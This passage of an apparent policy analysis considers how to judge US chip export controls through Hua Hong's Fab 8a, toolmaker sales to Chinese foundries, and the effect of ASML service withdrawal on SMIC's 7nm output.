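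Fab 8a may be a better test of the export controls than Fab 6. It was thought to be under construction in April 2026, so Hua Hong probably still had to buy most of its equipment. If Fab 8a opens with Japanese and Chinese tools and makes advanced chips, the letters will have changed the factory's suppliers without stopping production. If it opens late or makes only 28nm chips, McGuire and Burnham will have a stronger case.

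Toolmakers' accounts could show a switch away from American machines earlier than production figures do. If Lam, Applied Materials and KLA sold less to Chinese foundries while Tokyo Electron, AMEC and Naura sold correspondingly more, that would suggest Hua Hong and others were making the switch. Total sales in China are a poor measure of this because they include sales to memory factories.

The argument about service can't be settled while ASML's engineers still work in China. If they had to leave, SMIC's output would probably fall first, since it has more 7nm production to lose. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to become unusable within a year, while FDD Action allows a few years. Both forecasts would be wrong if Chinese engineers and parts suppliers kept SMIC's 7nm output at its old rate for three years.
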